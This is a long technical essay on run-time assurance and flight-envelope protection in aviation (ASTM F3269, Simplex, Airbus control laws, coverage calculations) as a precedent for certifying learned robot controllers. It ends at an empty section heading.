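# Run-time assurance in aviation as a precedent for certifying learned robot controllers

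## Why aviation bounds some functions at run time

Run-time assurance is a way to keep an aircraft or other machine safe while it relies on a function that nobody has shown to be safe in advance. Trusted equipment checks the function's behaviour during operation and replaces or corrects its output when needed. The function may be an off-the-shelf autopilot, a neural network or a human pilot. Flight-envelope protection on fly-by-wire aircraft is an older, related method that stops commands from taking the aircraft past its aerodynamic or structural limits. Run-time assurance is more recent as a written route to certification. ASTM International, a standards body, published its first standard practice for it in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. Learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial rather than from written rules, are one of the main reasons for interest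 in the method, because they fit poorly into aviation's normal approval process.

### Design-time assurance and where it runs out

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which the developer shows before use, through controlled development and verification, that a function behaves as required. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes this conventional approach, in which engineers treat each piece of hardware and software as an independent contributor to the aircraft's safety and assess the risk posed by its failure.

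That assessment sets a design assurance level, which specifies how rigorous development must be. Level A applies where faulty behaviour could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Level B applies where it could seriously or fatally injure a small number of people on board, level C where it might cause discomfort and perhaps injuries, and level D where it might cause some inconvenience. Level E applies where it would have no effect on the aircraft's capability or the pilot's workload.

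For software, the level determines how much of DO-178C a developer has to satisfy. DO-178C is guidance from the standards organisation RTCA, which finished the current version in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructs the argument that DO-178C implies. At level D, the developer argues that the high-level software requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and that the finished code satisfies those software requirements. From level C upwards, the argument also includes low-level requirements and a software architecture between the high-level requirements and the code, so that an assessor can trace a line of code back to the reason it exists. Holloway and Graydon also observed that this argument depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, both of which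 come from outside it.

The higher levels add a few objectives, but mainly they require more independent checking. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* lists 62 objectives for level C and 71 for level A. The number that someone other than the original developer must verify rises from 5 to 30.

This process is hard to apply to a trained neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), the first edition of F3269, lists requirements, traceability and coverage, test cases, and the elimination of unintended functionality as hard to produce for such functions. The developers of a network that steers a drone from camera images can write a high-level requirement, such as a minimum distance from buildings, but nobody writes the low-level ones. Training sets the network's numerical weights, and no engineer can readily identify which weights keep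 the drone away from buildings or say what the others do. Running every line of the code in tests also proves little, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every image.

That leaves testing the behaviour itself, which is hard to do at the reliability aviation requires. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" event, a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying. Some researchers have built and verified neural network controllers with provable safety properties, but Hobbs and colleagues judged that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. A network may therefore fly better than the alternatives and still lack the evidence needed to certify it.

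Conventional avionics software is not proven either. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, point out that developers do not test it exhaustively. They use quality steps, checklists and verification practices to raise confidence in it. Such software therefore differs from a neural network in degree, but the difference is large because hand-written code has requirements and structure to which those steps apply.

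Hook and colleagues looked for another route because autopilots were expensive for small aircraft. A simple two-axis autopilot that had been state of the art fifteen years earlier cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, and the installed equipment was sometimes worth more than the aeroplane. Loss of control accounted for over 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft. An FAA-industry committee had found that putting autopilots in the 100,000 or more aircraft equipped for instrument flight would halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in poor visibility. If that estimate is roughly right, the cost of producing certification evidence was keeping out equipment that would have saved lives.

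### The architecture in outline

Run-time assurance leaves the awkward function alone and asks engineers to produce their evidence about the equipment around it. ASTM builds the arrangement from five parts:

- The unassured function does the work. ASTM calls it the "complex function".
- The input manager checks incoming data, so that the monitor and the recovery function receive only data they can rely on.
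- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or the output of the unassured function, with set limits, and selects which source is in control.
- The switch passes exactly one output to the aircraft, as the monitor directs.
- The recovery function supplies an alternative output that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

Developers still have to assure the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function to the level the safety assessment requires. Run-time assurance therefore depends on design-time assurance, but shifts that work to components that engineers can specify and test.

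In the best-known system of this kind, the unassured function is the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed from another aircraft for the student to recover. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system hands control back once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as the first worked example in F3269-21 and classes the pilot as unassured. A pilot's licence provides some evidence of reliability, but it does not fully cover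 the ways people fail.

That design does not depend on how the pilot thinks, which is why it attracts people who build learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the safety mechanism gets no harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not need to repeat the check when they change the controller.

The people who developed run-time assurance mostly hold that it does not excuse a poor controller. Hobbs and colleagues want it to add to existing confidence in the controller, not replace it. ASTM tells designers not to use it to make up for a poor design, and the 2017 edition of its standard treats repeated recoveries in a single mission as a possible sign that the function is performing improperly. Hook and colleagues want at least some evidence that the controller is capable in part of the flight envelope, under stated conditions. Their caution seems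 right, because the protection holds only where the monitor and the recovery function both work, and a controller that keeps approaching the safety limit relies on them more often.

### From Simplex to F3269-21

The idea comes from manufacturing as well as aviation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce a new controller while the plant keeps running, and demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. In 2001, Lui Sha, a co-author, summarised the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

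Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained run-time bounding with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then set a timer and check whether the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the minimum speed is known.

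A wrong answer is easy to recognise in sorting, but it may be impossible to determine whether a control command is the right one. Sha's solution was to check a weaker condition, whether the next state would still lie within the margin in which the simple controller can keep the system stable. Simplex rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other without establishing that it is right.

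Sha found the same thinking in aircraft already flying. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha also described an autopilot certified to level A that is steered by a flight guidance system certified only to level C because of its complexity. Engineers were therefore already mixing certification levels by 2008, but they worked out each case separately.

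The 777 example also shows how this design limits the complex controller, which may operate only where the simple one can recover the aircraft. Hook and colleagues noted that, for this reason, it had been difficult in earlier research with a single recovery controller to justify a performance gain from the complex controller. They preferred several recovery mechanisms, each covering a different part of the flight envelope.

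*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, traces the term "run-time assurance" to two American companies, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, in about 2002. The study started from the premise that adaptive software has a near-infinite number of states, so engineers cannot test them all before use. If they could provably bound the software's behaviour instead, part of the burden of testing would shift to the bounding mechanism. The study examined which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds, how to compute them fast enough to switch in flight, how to preserve timing, and how modelling could speed up the work. It also reported that nobody had yet produced a common framework for autonomous vehicles that engineers could implement.

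ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft published an architecture, F3269-17, four years later. Industry soon considered how it could apply to machine learning. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as ASTM's complex function, and accepts that the component may still behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

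The second edition, F3269-21, is a thorough rewrite. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the working group, list its aims in *ASTM F3269*: more guidance on monitors, more worked examples, a comparison with other architectures, and requirements that state the performance needed but leave the implementation open. ASTM also publishes a marked-up comparison of the two editions, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

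| Subject | F3269-17 | F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|
| System to keep safe | The unmanned aircraft in flight | A "larger system", such as an aircraft or one of its subsystems |
| Complex function | Software whose effect on the aircraft is difficult to predict | Any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted design assurance; a person may also fill the role |
| What the monitor checks | The state of the aircraft | The larger system, the output of the complex function, or both |
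| Input manager | Combines sensor data and monitors the sensors | Checks unassured data and outputs assured data |

The new definition of a complex function has the widest consequences. The criterion changed from unpredictability in 2017 to missing evidence in 2021, so a predictable automotive part with no aviation paperwork now qualifies alongside a neural network. ASTM also added a procedure for determining coverage, the operating conditions in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function are available. It now aims to let developers upgrade the unassured function after the first certification with as little change to the approval as possible, which may be the document's most valuable goal for developers who expect to retrain their controller.

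F3269 is a voluntary practice that ASTM wrote with unmanned aircraft in mind, though it says the practice may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems. In the 2017 text, ASTM expected it to become "an acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the agency's own guidance on safety assessment much the same status. In 2021 ASTM stated that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. That gap has not closed everywhere. ASTM's work item *WK98413* (2026), opened in March, responds to regulators' concern about complex technologies in lower-level aircraft, which are currently exempt from development assurance.

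### The robot side

Factories already bound their robots in a similar way. An industrial robot runs a task program, which its operators may change often. A safety-rated controller enforces limits on speed, position or separation from people, whatever the task program commands. If the arm goes too fast or leaves its permitted zone, the controller stops it. Engineers therefore gather most of their rigorous evidence for the safety function rather than the task program.

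Machinery standards grade a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), based chiefly on how likely the function is to fail dangerously. These levels are easy to confuse with aviation's design assurance levels, which describe the rigour of development. The letters also run in opposite directions, so A is the most demanding level in aviation and a is the least demanding in machinery.

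A learned controller could replace the task program while the safety-rated limits stay as they are. Hobbs and colleagues already count manipulator arms and walking robots among the applications of run-time assurance. But a learned controller can make a harmful choice, such as gripping the wrong object, at a permitted speed and position, and limits on speed or position will not prevent it. Aviation engineers have worked for more than two decades on what to assure, and how thoroughly, when they cannot assure the function itself. Does their practice show how to approve a learned robot controller?

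## Flight-envelope protection on fly-by-wire aircraft

Since 1988, when Airbus introduced the A320, computers on airliners have limited what a pilot can make the aircraft do. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the computers read the pilot's controls electrically and work out how far to move each surface on the wings and tail. The engineers who write the software can therefore also decide which commands it will not carry out in full. This long record of automatic limits overriding pilots makes envelope protection an obvious but imperfect precedent for putting hard limits around a learned controller.

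### From the stick to the control surfaces

Airbus calls its standard control mode normal law. In this mode, the sidestick's fore-and-aft position sets a target load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight. It does not directly set the angle of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. A centred stick commands 1 g, the load factor of level flight, so the aircraft holds its path without the pilot trimming it. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate. The computers compare these targets with the aircraft's measured motion, calculate the surface movements needed, and signal the actuators.

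Airbus (2023) describes the envelope protections as embedded in the control laws, and the FAA noted in its requirements for the A350 that those laws change as the aircraft approaches a limit. Near the edge of the envelope, the same stick movement may have less effect or command something different. Robotics engineers would recognise this as a safety filter, a component that alters a controller's command only as far as safety requires. In ASTM's arrangement, by contrast, a switch passes control to a separate recovery function.

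The main limits in normal law are:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack (between the wing and the oncoming air) | A value below the stall |
| Load factor | 2.5 g to −1 g with flaps and slats retracted; 2 g to 0 g with them extended |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, falling to 25° at low speed; 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67°, or 40° while high-speed protection is active |
| Speed | About 16 knots above the maximum operating speed, with the stick held fully forward |

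The bank and speed figures are for the A320 and come from FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for flight simulator users, so they are less authoritative than figures from a manufacturer's manual. The bank limit is consistent with the load-factor limit, since a level turn at 67° requires about 2.5 g. According to FlyByWire, the automatic nose-up command starts at 6 knots above the maximum operating speed. On the A350, according to the FAA, if the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the aircraft ends up 10 knots below the design dive speed, which engineers use to size the structure. Releasing the stick brings the aircraft back below its maximum operating speed.

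The angle-of-attack limit changes with flight conditions, so Airbus has to find it through flight tests. At high altitude, a large aircraft shakes as the angle increases, and the shaking becomes severe at smaller angles as the aircraft nears the speed of sound. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes two sets of tests. In the first, crews measure the limit with the protections off. In the second, they turn the protections on and adjust them until the aircraft stays within the limit even with the stick fully back, while reducing manoeuvrability as little as possible.

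### A stick held fully back

Suppose a pilot closes the throttles, pulls the stick to its rear stop and keeps it there. The wing has to produce a lift coefficient of C = nW/(qS), where n is the load factor, W the weight, S the wing area and q the dynamic pressure, which is proportional to the square of the airspeed. At 1 g, losing a tenth of the speed cuts q by 19%, so the wing needs a lift coefficient 23% higher. It gets this by meeting the air at a larger angle. Beyond a certain angle the airflow separates from the wing, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. On an Airbus in normal law, the sequence is different:

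1. The stick at first commands load factor, and the load-factor and pitch limits restrain the pull.
2. As the aircraft slows, the angle of attack passes a threshold called alpha-prot. The stick now commands angle of attack directly. Centring it would give alpha-prot, and holding it fully back gives a higher value, alpha-max, which is still below the stall.
3. If the angle continues to increase, a function called alpha floor advances the engines to full thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers.
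4. The aircraft settles at or below alpha-max with the stick still on its stop. It may be descending, but the wing has not stalled and the pilot can still steer.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR require the manufacturer to demonstrate that no manoeuvre by the pilot can stall the aircraft. Test pilots slow the aircraft by no more than one knot per second until the stick reaches its stop, hold it there until the flight path is steady, and then recover. They do this in straight flight and in 30° turns, with and without power. They also repeat the test in clear air, slowing the aircraft at rates up to the fastest they can achieve. Pilots fly some tests with alpha floor switched off, so the angle-of-attack limit must work without that system's automatic increase in engine thrust.

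US Airways Flight 1549 tested angle-of-attack protection in a real emergency. In January 2009, the A320 hit a flock of geese, lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. In the last 150 feet of the descent, it was flying slowly enough for the protection to act. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) concluded that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling.

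According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the protection also inhibited the flare, in which a pilot normally raises the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. Airbus's simulation for the investigation showed that the control law had weakened the captain's nose-up commands in the last 50 feet, although the aircraft was still about 3.5° below its maximum angle of attack. Part of the law damps slow pitching oscillations, and it opposed the nose-up pull that the captain needed. Even a well-tested limiter can restrict a command that would have been safe, especially in an emergency its designers did not anticipate.

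### Hard limits and soft limits

In normal law, a pilot cannot take an Airbus past its flight-envelope limits by pulling harder. The crew must first put the aircraft into a control law with fewer protections. On the Boeing 777, motors push back on the control column once the pilot reaches a limit, and the resistance increases if the pilot keeps going, but a pilot who uses enough force can still exceed the limit.

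Airbus argues that a hard limit frees pilots from guessing how hard they can safely maneuver. A pilot who hears a terrain warning may have only seconds to climb, and very few airline pilots have ever flown at 2.5 g, so without a limiter they might pull too gently for fear of losing control. A limiter lets them pull the stick to its stop at once and get the aircraft's maximum safe performance. It might also have saved American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300 that lost its tail fin in 2001 after its pilot made excessive rudder inputs.

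Hard limits can also make the aircraft lighter. An airliner must stay controllable and structurally sound up to its design dive speed, and the margin above normal operating speed depends on how much speed the aircraft could gain in an upset. *CS-25 Amendment 13*, a revision of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aeroplanes, includes a calculation of this margin based on a 20-second dive at 7.5° below the original path. For aircraft with high-speed protection, it has a separate calculation in which the pilot uses up to full control authority to try to hold the dive against the system. Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023) explains that the protection permits a lower design dive speed, which reduces loads and saves significant weight.

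The structure then depends on the limiter. If the A350's high-speed protection is known to be inoperative, the FAA allows the aircraft to depart only with lower maximum speeds, and the cockpit displays and warnings must match them. A robot builder who relies on a limiter to justify a lighter guard or a smaller separation distance would need a similar rule for when the limiter is out of service.

The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost control after an engine failure and fell into a near-vertical dive. They recovered at about 10,000 feet by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. A hard limiter could have prevented them from pulling that hard. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept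 it level after the engine failed. That is plausible if the protections are still working when the emergency begins.

Accident statistics do not settle whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection, but it includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with such protection. These generations also differ from older ones in many other ways. The figure is therefore decent evidence that newer aircraft are safer as a package, but not that hard limits are better than soft ones.

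The choice between soft and hard limits is easier for a learned controller than for a pilot. A soft limit makes sense when whoever pushes against it may have a good reason to exceed it and the judgement to recognise that reason. Nobody has evidence that an uncertified neural network has such judgement, so its limits should be hard. Designers must then think more carefully about cases in which the limit itself would do harm.

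### Paired channels and degraded laws

A fault in a limiter with final authority could be as dangerous as the pilot error it is meant to prevent. Airbus therefore builds each main flight control computer with two channels. The command channel calculates where the control surfaces should go and sends the signal to move them. The monitor channel makes the same calculation with separately developed software and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set amount for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The A330 has three primary and two secondary computers, of different designs, so that a single design mistake is unlikely to disable all five. Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three dissimilar processors.

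The monitor channel checks whether two calculations agree, whereas the safety monitor in ASTM's architecture checks whether the aircraft is staying within limits. Two channels that receive the same false data can agree on a dangerous command. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) shows this happening on a Qantas A330, which pitched down in response to false angle-of-attack readings.

Comparing outputs also suits a conventional control law better than a learned one. Programs written by two teams from the same equations should give nearly the same output, but two neural networks trained separately for the same task might produce different but acceptable movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A monitor that treated every difference as a fault would keep stopping the robot unnecessarily. A robot builder could still run two copies of the same network to catch a failing processor,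 but both copies would have the same learned mistakes.

When failures take away too many computers or too much sensor data, an Airbus moves to a simpler control law. Airbus states that the normal-law protections remain available after any single failure, but that some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. The main steps down are:

- **Alternate law** follows certain double or triple failures. It keeps the load-factor limit but may lose the protection against stalling, depending on what has failed.
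- **Direct law** follows more serious losses, such as the failure of all three inertial reference units. The stick position sets the surface position, and all the protections are gone.
- **Mechanical backup** covers a total loss of electrical power. The pilot has only the trim wheel and rudder pedals.

Losing both engines can be enough to put the aircraft into alternate law. On Flight 1549, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without first completing the emergency checklist. The NTSB found that this kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection, and improved the outcome of the ditching.

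When flight-envelope protection degrades, the regulators' rules put more responsibility on the crew. A protected Airbus needs no stall warning in normal operation because it should not be able to stall. But the FAA requires a conventional warning after any protection failure that the manufacturer cannot show to be extremely improbable. EASA requires the system to alert the crew when the control mode degrades. These measures can still fail. In 2009, the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447, an A330, iced up and the aircraft dropped into alternate law, after which the crew stalled it.

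An Airbus is a poor model for how a robot should respond to losing the data its limits need. The aircraft removes the limits and gives the pilot more direct control, which is reasonable because the pilot is the backup. With an uncertified learned controller, the same design would remove the protection and leave the least trusted component in control. A robot that loses its limiter has to take control away from the learned policy and go to a safe state.

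### How regulators certify the protections

Neither the FAA nor EASA had rules for envelope protection when fly-by-wire airliners appeared, and the FAA still approves it mostly case by case. The main American handling rule requires that a pilot of average skill be able to fly the aircraft smoothly through its operational manoeuvres. The FAA considers this inadequate for a system that limits the pilot's commands, so it issues special conditions, which are extra requirements added to a particular model's certification basis.

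For earlier aircraft, the FAA wrote separate conditions for load factor, high speed, and pitch and roll, along with some general ones. It asked an advisory committee in 2014 to propose a common standard, and the committee reported in 2017. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR apply its recommendation through six requirements:

- The protections must not unduly limit manoeuvring, including in emergencies.
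- The way each protection begins to act must suit the phase of flight and the manoeuvre, and must not conflict with the pilot's control of the aircraft.
- If gusts, tolerances or a rapid manoeuvre carry the aircraft slightly past a limit, the result must not be unsafe.
- The protections must not upset control in expected turbulence or impede recovery from wind shear.
- Protections that act at the same time must not interact badly or take the wrong priority.
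- If the aircraft is already outside its limits, the protections must not hinder its recovery.

All but the third guard against harm that the limiter itself could cause. The last one addresses the concern raised by Flight 006, at least on paper. The FAA adopted the set as proposed after receiving one comment, from a pilots' union that supported it. The A321neo XLR's stall protection needed its own special conditions the following year.

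EASA has written more of this into permanent rules. Its Amendment 13 requires a load-factor limiting system to leave at least 2.5 g available with flaps and slats retracted. EASA's *Equivalent Safety Finding Normal Load Factor Limiting System* (2021) explains that pilots must still be able to change path suddenly to avoid terrain or obstacles. Airbus's upper limit is as tight as the European rule allows. Robot safety standards usually focus on how fast a machine may move or how close it may come. Some learned controllers will also need a minimum level of available maneuverability, because a mobile robot with too strict an acceleration limit may be unable to get out of someone's way.

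The same EASA document proposed replacing the numerical test in one rule, which allowed a tighter limit on nose-down manoeuvres if the aircraft could still change its path by 5° per second. A test pilot would instead decide whether the change of path was satisfactory. EASA argued that this is at least as safe as a pass-or-fail number that engineers could check in a desktop simulation. That may be right for aircraft, which have a long tradition of skilled test pilots. A learned controller cannot report that the response felt too slow, so assessors of robots would probably have to keep the number.

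Boeing asked EASA to include the committee's full set of general requirements in that decision. EASA declined in its *Comment Response Document* (2021) but promised to use the full proposal in a later update of the rules. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) contains 20 proposed changes, none on envelope protection. In June 2026, the FAA published its own proposal to reduce the need for special conditions. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists changes to cabins, aircraft systems and propulsion controls, and does not mention envelope protection. Regulators may likewise approve individual robot designs for decades before they agree on a general rule.

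### How far the precedent goes

Envelope protection shows that regulators will let an assured limiter have final authority in service. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 describe a system that prevents the pilot from "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding the load-factor limits. The FAA approved the system knowing that a pilot might have reasons to exceed those limits.

Developers must build the software in the primary flight controls to level A, and that software includes the protections. The autopilot, whose commands also pass through the flight control computers, is certified too. The unassured source of commands in an Airbus is the pilot, who has years of training and a licence. Envelope protection therefore does not show that regulators accept uncertified control software behind a limiter. Sha's example of a level C guidance system steering a level A autopilot comes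 closer, but level C still requires substantial evidence.

The best argument for the precedent is that F3269-21 expressly lets a human fill the role of the unassured function. On this view, regulators have already approved limits around something nobody can verify. Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighters is another example. The FAA's stall tests support the argument, since the aircraft must resist a stall even when the pilot holds the stick on its stop. If the limit works for any stick movement, it should not matter whether a pilot or a neural network makes it.

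The reply is convincing about the architecture, but it does not justify extending the approval to learned controllers. One reason is that a learned controller may need the limiter far more often than a pilot does. As an illustration, if a limiter fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, and a pilot needs it once in 10,000 flight hours, the combined failure rate is one in a billion per hour. If a learned controller needs the same limiter every hour, the rate is one in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times worse. The controller can also produce inputs that a test pilot physically cannot, such as reversing its command many times a second, so tests flown by hand would not cover them.

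Envelope protection also doesn't cover most of the pilot's job. An A320 can fly into a mountain at a normal speed, bank angle and angle of attack, and the airline relies on the crew to prevent that. Regulators accept this because they have separate evidence that crews can manage the hazards envelope protection doesn't cover. A developer who replaces the pilot with a learned controller loses that evidence, and must either extend the limits to cover the remaining hazards or show that the controller can manage them.

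The six general requirements carry over to robot controllers better than the approval does. For example, a robot arm's speed limit and separation limit may act at the same time, so engineers need to decide in advance which takes priority. The limiter also needs to let an arm that has left its permitted zone move back in.

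## Setting the scope, the assurance level and the coverage

A limit protects only against the hazards its designers accounted for, so much of a bounded controller's safety depends on decisions made before anyone designs a monitor. Under F3269-21, engineers have to decide what must stay safe, how severe a failure of the unassured function would be, and in which conditions the monitor and recovery function can handle that failure.

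### What has to stay safe

The larger system is the thing to be protected. It contains the unassured function and the assured components around it, supplies them with data and acts on their output. In their description of the draft second edition, Nagarajan and colleagues let the applicant define the larger system in cooperation with the certification authority. They accept a propulsion system as a larger system, and they would also apply the method to an algorithm that merges readings from several sensors.

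The choice of larger system determines which harms count, because the predefined bounds are the limits that keep that system in a safe state. If the developer of a kitchen robot defines the larger system as the arm alone, the bounds will cover joint angles, speeds and motor loads, and the arm can stay within them and still burn the cook. If the definition also includes the objects the arm handles and the people within its reach, the burn counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The wider definition is harder to satisfy, but it is usually the right one for a robot that works near people.

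Narrow definitions are still useful inside a wider one. ASTM allows several run-time assurance systems in one aircraft, as long as no two compete to supply the same output. A robot builder could likewise bound the gripper and the arm separately, but would still need someone to look for harms that arise when the two act together.

The larger system can also be defined by its operation. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that would fly low over unpopulated land. Its risk assessment rated the flights as low risk because few people would be underneath. To keep the drone away from populated areas, a run-time assurance system enforces a geofence, a boundary on the map, and terminates the flight if the drone violates it. The monitor does not have to assess how well the drone is flying. However, the low risk rating depends on the geofence, so there must be strong evidence that the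 geofence works. Nagarajan and colleagues list other limits that developers could enforce this way, including flight duration, cruise altitude, cruise speed and the aircraft's size and weight.

### How much assurance each component needs

The safety assessment starts from the unassured function. The designer works out how its failure would affect the larger system, and uses the answer to set the design assurance level of the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound a function need the same level that the function would have needed. For example, if a flight controller's failure could be catastrophic, all the components that bound it need level A. Hook and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the monitor, switch and recovery system, but their architecture had no separate input manager.

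An accident requires the unassured function to misbehave and the protection to fail when it does. Nobody has good evidence for how often the function will misbehave, so a cautious assessor assumes that it always will. The protection must then meet the safety target alone.

Nagarajan and colleagues allow a level A recovery function to be less capable than the function it replaces, as long as it works safely in all the conditions in which that function operates. For example, a landing routine that is slow and clumsy may be enough.

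Designers should also assess the harm that the assured components could cause by acting when they shouldn't. A robot steadying a patient might do more harm by letting go than by finishing a movement slightly off course. In that case, the assurance level should be based on false activation, the worse of the two failures.

Hook and colleagues thought that evidence about the unassured function should still count. They wrote that the controller "need not be a total black box", and Nagarajan and colleagues later summarised the idea as partial credit for any development assurance already done. On this view, engineers who have tested and examined a capability in a particular context can argue that it is safe there, even if its software did not come from a design assurance process. Hook and colleagues also wanted developers to design an autopilot with run-time assurance in mind, or to add instrumentation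 that shows the reasoning behind its calculations as it makes them.

Neither group specifies what the credit allows. It probably should not allow a lower assurance level for the monitor, because ASTM ties that level to the hazard a failure would create, which tests do not reduce even if they make a failure less likely. A better use is to justify the scope of operation. Hook and colleagues proposed letting untrusted code run only in specific, tested conditions for which a recovery mechanism is ready. Test evidence could also support an estimate of how often the controller will need its monitor.

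Credit for testing still applies to a learned controller, but the instrumentation mostly does not, because developers can seldom say which of a neural network's internal values would be wrong. The network could output its own confidence, but ASTM does not let the monitor rely directly on unassured data of this kind. Robot assessors assign rigour similarly, through performance levels, and they will also have to decide how much credit to give a learned policy's test record.

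### Calculating the coverage

For each recovery function, engineers find the set of operating conditions in which they can show at design time that it will keep the larger system safe. Call these sets R₁, R₂ and so on. For each monitor, they find the conditions in which they can show that it will detect misbehaviour, and these sets are M₁, M₂ and so on. ASTM defines the coverage D as

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

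The symbol ∪ means everything in any of the sets, and ∩ means only what they all share. ASTM requires designers to use the system only inside its coverage, because nothing bounds the larger system's behaviour outside that coverage.

Take an invented delivery drone that flies at heights up to 120 metres, and suppose that height is the only condition that matters. Its engineers have assured two monitors and two recovery functions:

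| Component | Purpose | Heights at which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Descent monitor | Detects a dangerously fast descent | 0–50 m |
| Traffic monitor | Detects another aircraft on a collision course | 30–120 m |
| Landing function | Lands the drone directly below | 0–40 m |
| Hover function | Holds the drone where it is | 60–120 m |

The monitors together work from the ground to 120 metres, but the recovery functions work only from 0 to 40 metres and from 60 to 120. The coverage is therefore those two bands. Between 40 and 60 metres, a monitor can detect trouble, but no recovery function can deal with it.

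ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected sets like these, but the formula does not test whether the larger system can get from one to another. This drone cannot reach the upper band without crossing the gap. Nagarajan and colleagues say developers can either develop another monitor or recovery function or disallow operation in the gap. Disallowing it here would in practice rule out the upper band too.

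The problem is worse in the upper band. At 100 metres the only working monitor detects traffic, and the only working recovery function hovers, which could leave the drone in the other aircraft's path. Hovering would stop a fast descent, but the descent monitor doesn't work at that height. The formula still marks 100 metres as covered because it is equivalent to pairing every recovery function with every monitor and combining the overlaps, whether or not the two address the same danger. If the landing function deals with both dangers, and other aircraft never fly below 30 metres, the drone is fully protected only from 0 to 40 metres.

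Suppose the engineers then extend the descent monitor to 120 metres, so that it can trigger the hover function. The drone stops falling and holds its position until its battery runs low. It then has to leave the coverage and descend through the gap, where no recovery function works.

Nagarajan and colleagues use stricter wording that would catch both mistakes. They require each operating point to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function, and a recovery function that can keep the larger system in a safe state. Hovering is not suitable for a traffic conflict, and a hover that ends in an unprotected descent does not keep the drone safe. But they then describe the result as all the points where at least one monitor and one recovery function are available, which is the looser test again.

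F3269-21 provides some of this protection outside the coverage formula. It requires the monitor to select a suitable recovery function and that function to stay within the predefined bounds. A designer who met every requirement should therefore find the drone's faults, but one who relied only on the formula might not. An assessor could ask for a table that lists, for each hazard, the monitor that detects it, the recovery function that responds to it, the conditions in which that pair works, and the state in which the recovery ends.

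Once engineers have worked out the coverage, the system also needs a way to keep the unassured function inside it. In the safety argument that Hook and colleagues sketched for a small aircraft, the assured system prevents the autopilot from engaging if the aircraft is already in an unsafe region, and disengages it if the aircraft enters one. A robot also needs the check before engagement, because a person may push the arm into an unusual position before switching on the learned controller.

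### Flight 587 and the missing variable

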